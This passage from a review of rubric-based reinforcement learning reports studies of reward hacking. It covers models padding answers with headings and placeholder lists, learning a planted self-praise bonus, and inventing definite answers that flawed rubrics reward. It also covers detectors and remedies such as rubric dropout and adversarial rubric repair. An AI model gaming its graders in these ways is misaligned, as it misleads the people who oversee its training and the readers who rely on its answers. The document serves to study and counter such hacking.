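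The factual correctness scale also counts errors regardless of the answer's length. An answer with one or two minor errors earns a 5, and an answer with five or more earns a 1. A model that writes almost three times as much will therefore lose marks even if its error rate stays the same. This may explain much of the drop, because meeting more inclusion criteria was unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = −0.01). With a weak grader, that share can also rise, as it did after GRPO in the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues.

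So the longer answers contain more true statements and more false ones. A doctor who can spot the false statements may prefer the longer answers, but a patient who can't is probably better off with the shorter one.

The results on HealthBench are less negative. The strong-grader model's score rose by about 10 points, although HealthBench's rubrics also put 76.1% of their weight on inclusion and so share some of the same bias. When the panel models judged without the rubrics, they still preferred the starting model, but only in 57% of the 718 cases where neither method of judging ended in a tie. The overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Answers also grew less on these conversations, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, which is consistent with length causing much of the judges' dislike.

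Judging without a rubric favoured the starting model over the trained model in all four main runs. The closest result was in the science run with the strong grader, where the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction, because all the judges were models and each setting had only one training run.

The explanation based on inclusion criteria also rests only on a correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would be to repeat the training with more weight on correctness and brevity and see whether the rubric-free judges changed their preference. Li and colleagues tried negative criteria, which lowered their model's HealthBench score by 3 points. This result is inconclusive because HealthBench mostly rewards inclusion and may undervalue a shorter, more careful answer.

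### What would carry over to chat and writing

This experiment included no chat or writing prompts, but grader errors should occur in those tasks too. Crediting an answer that meets only half of a two-part criterion is a reading mistake that doesn't depend on the medical content. A grader could just as easily credit a story for a character who "changes and regrets it" when the character only changes. Criteria that a program checks, such as word limits, are much less prone to these errors.

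The incentive to add material should also carry over. RubricHub uses the same three-step process to write its chat and writing rubrics, and the card-game rubric described earlier gave concision very little weight. Li and colleagues also trained only on positive criteria, and their models could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, compared with 2,000 in this experiment.

False claims do harm in an answer to a chat question about tax or history, but hardly any in a short story. The equivalent fault in fiction would be spelling out every required element so that the grader can't miss it.

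The judges' preference for the starting model is the medical result least likely to carry over unchanged to chat and writing. On Arena-Hard, where the judge also isn't given the training rubric, RubricHub's chat model beat the SFT model by a wide margin. Human readers preferred stories from the model trained in *Rubric Curriculum RL* to the starting model's. Either rubric RL improves chat and stories more than it improves medical answers, or Arena-Hard's judge penalizes length and small errors less than judges with the medical instructions did. Researchers could find out by having RubricHub's chat answers judged under each set of instructions.

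### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't tell exactly when reward hacking begins because they can't observe an answer's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem in June 2026 with the experiment described earlier, in which a second judge added a bonus for a chosen trait such as self-praise. Their experiment also covers instruction following, which the panel study doesn't.

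The researchers recorded the rubric score separately from the bonus, so they could see when the model began to earn the bonus in ways that hurt its performance on the task. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the trait. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

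Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight runs.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | a certain format | step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | certain words | step 116 | 1.09 |
| Medical | self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |
| Medical | certain words | step 91 | 0.91 |
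| Medical | phrases of blessing | step 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio compares how often the trait appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the trait was more common in successful answers. In both subjects, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. This is plausibly because ordinary training already reinforces a trait that tends to appear in good answers, so the model soon encounters the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly.

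Once hacking began, the trait's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format bias was the exception, probably because the format was hard to produce. When asked for it directly, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other traits.

RL on medical prompts with only the rubric score as the reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When a bonus for self-praise was deliberately added to the reward, the score fell to 36.1. WritingBench fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with the rubric score alone and to 3.3 with the bonus. Training only on medical rubrics can therefore make a model worse at writing even when the reward has no deliberate flaw.

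Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to which part of a score came from the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the model found, measures how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the training step at which it took hold.

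Over the six runs, the best version's estimates of the onset were off by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. The format run accounted for 82 of the 120. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps in total, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that looked at each step on its own failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs, because a habit is hard to recognise without earlier answers to compare it with.

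All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison shows how accurately a detector identifies when hacking starts, but not how often it raises a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real grader has many weaknesses that a model could exploit at the same time.

### Dropping criteria at random

A better grader is the most obvious remedy for wrong credit, and the panel study shows that it helps a great deal. A cheaper remedy is to make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, always leaving at least three criteria. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock opening that satisfies "well organised" then earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion.

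On average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favours, at least before GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. It adds noise to an answer's lead over the rest of its group, with a variance of:

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Here f is the share of criteria dropped, wₖ is a criterion's weight, and δₖ is the difference between the answer's verdict on that criterion and the group's average. An answer that leads by 6 points on one criterion gets six times as much variance as one that leads by 1 point on each of six. Dropout should therefore slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an unproven intuition.

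GPT-4o-mini graded the answers of Qwen3 models as they trained on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, scored the models on ResearchQA and on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench. The table gives Claude's scores, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and test | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
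|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, the problem can become severe when the grader is weak. The 8-billion-parameter science model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, while its score from GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, stayed high. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly headings and placeholder lists.

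Dropout slowed this decline but didn't stop it. With 50% of criteria dropped, the same model still lost 16.4 points. In every row of the table, the best score without dropout is higher than the late score with it. A developer who could run occasional checks with a strong judge would have done better to stop training at the peak. Dropout is more useful for someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

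Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best overall. In the medical runs at 8 billion parameters, dropping 60% lowered the score late in training to 27.7, slightly below the score with no criteria dropped, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

The smaller gains may be due to chance, since almost every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which Yang, Guo and colleagues trained twice. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at 8 billion parameters are less likely to be due to chance.

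A variant of dropout removes criteria with similar meanings together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the published comparison. But the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs the variant scored 1.1 points lower.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all these answers against the benchmarks' own rubrics. The results therefore show that dropout reduces wrong credit, but not that readers would prefer the answers. Most of the team works at Scale AI, as does the panel study's team, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence of hacking.

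### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

Dropping criteria from a rubric doesn't add any that are missing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubrics written by language models reward an answer they shouldn't. Nobody can honestly complete its 169 tasks as asked. Each provides a few documents and asks for a conclusion they don't support, so a good answer has to explain the problem.

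One task is to give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence for patients in hospital. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer that gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

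The test of a rubric writer has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task and the documents, with no hint that the task is impossible.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks whether the designed answer makes claims that the documents don't support.

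A rubric fails if the unsupported answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Across the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric writers attempted, the failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that correctly stated what the documents support never failed on those 45 tasks, so it is possible to write a sound rubric for them.

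A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence cut the failure rate on the 45 hard tasks from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, although the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

The rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash. The range of 8% to 26% may therefore be too low, but the experiment can't show which checker is right.

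These rates also measure what a determined attacker can do after reading the rubric. A model in RL isn't shown the rubric and has to find exploits by trial and error, so it may miss many of them. Ordinary chat and writing requests seldom call for an impossible conclusion. The result matters most for chat questions about facts, where a rubric that requires a definite answer can train a model to invent one.

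### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar attack to repair rubrics before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. A grader confirms that the answer earns full marks, and another judge confirms the fault. A third model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

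In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added a check for that error. Repaired rubrics don't need to be much longer. On one set of test prompts, the average number of criteria per rubric rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy on chat. They trained three models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers without the rubrics. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores and style-controlled Arena-Hard scores.

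| Model and test | Before training | Rubrics written in one pass | Best other method | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 26.6 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 53.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 56.6 |
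| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 72.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 75.6 |

Repaired rubrics scored highest in every row, beating rubrics written in one pass by 0.7 to 6.2 points and the best alternative by 0.3 to 1.6. Most of these leads are individually small enough to be due to chance, though the pattern is consistent.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' method scored slightly lower than the rival method ChasingTail on raw AlpacaEval (39.6 compared with 40.0) but higher on the length-controlled version (33.6 compared with 31.9). They take this as indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce reward hacking, because padding is a common form of it. They used GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers when they tested the rubrics. If they also used it to grade answers during training, the grader and the benchmark judge came from the same model family, so the judge was not fully independent.

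### Changing the rubric during training

Nobody writing a rubric before training can anticipate every habit the model will pick up. RIFL's two added criteria dealt with habits the researchers had noticed in early runs. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of correction. After each batch, gpt-oss-120B examines the answers for signs of hacking and for flaws in the rubric. GPT-5.1 summarises the findings, looks up similar problems from earlier in the run, and adds, removes, rewrites or reweights criteria. It can also raise the standard once the model reliably meets the easier requirements.

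In the AMARIS experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained for up to 400 steps in each of several domains. On IFEval and IFBench, which are scored by code, the best version of AMARIS scored 81.9 and 37.2, compared with 80.4 and 35.0 for Rubric-ARM, the strongest earlier method on those tests. The leads are only about eight prompts on IFEval and seven on IFBench, so they could be due to chance. On writing, AMARIS scored 60.4 on WritingBench and 42.3 on EQ-Bench's creative writing test, compared with 56.9 and 39.0 for RL with RubricHub's fixed rubrics.

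The writing gains are larger than the variation of about 1 to 1.5 points between repeated evaluations of the same model. But training drew on GPT-5.1's knowledge throughout, so part of the advantage may come from a stronger model's help. The benchmark scores also don't show whether the gains came from less reward hacking or from better rubrics in general.

The two-round experiment by Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta gives more direct evidence about writing, because they kept one set of rubrics out of training. The model's score on that set improved only in the second round, which added rubrics aimed at the first round's faults.
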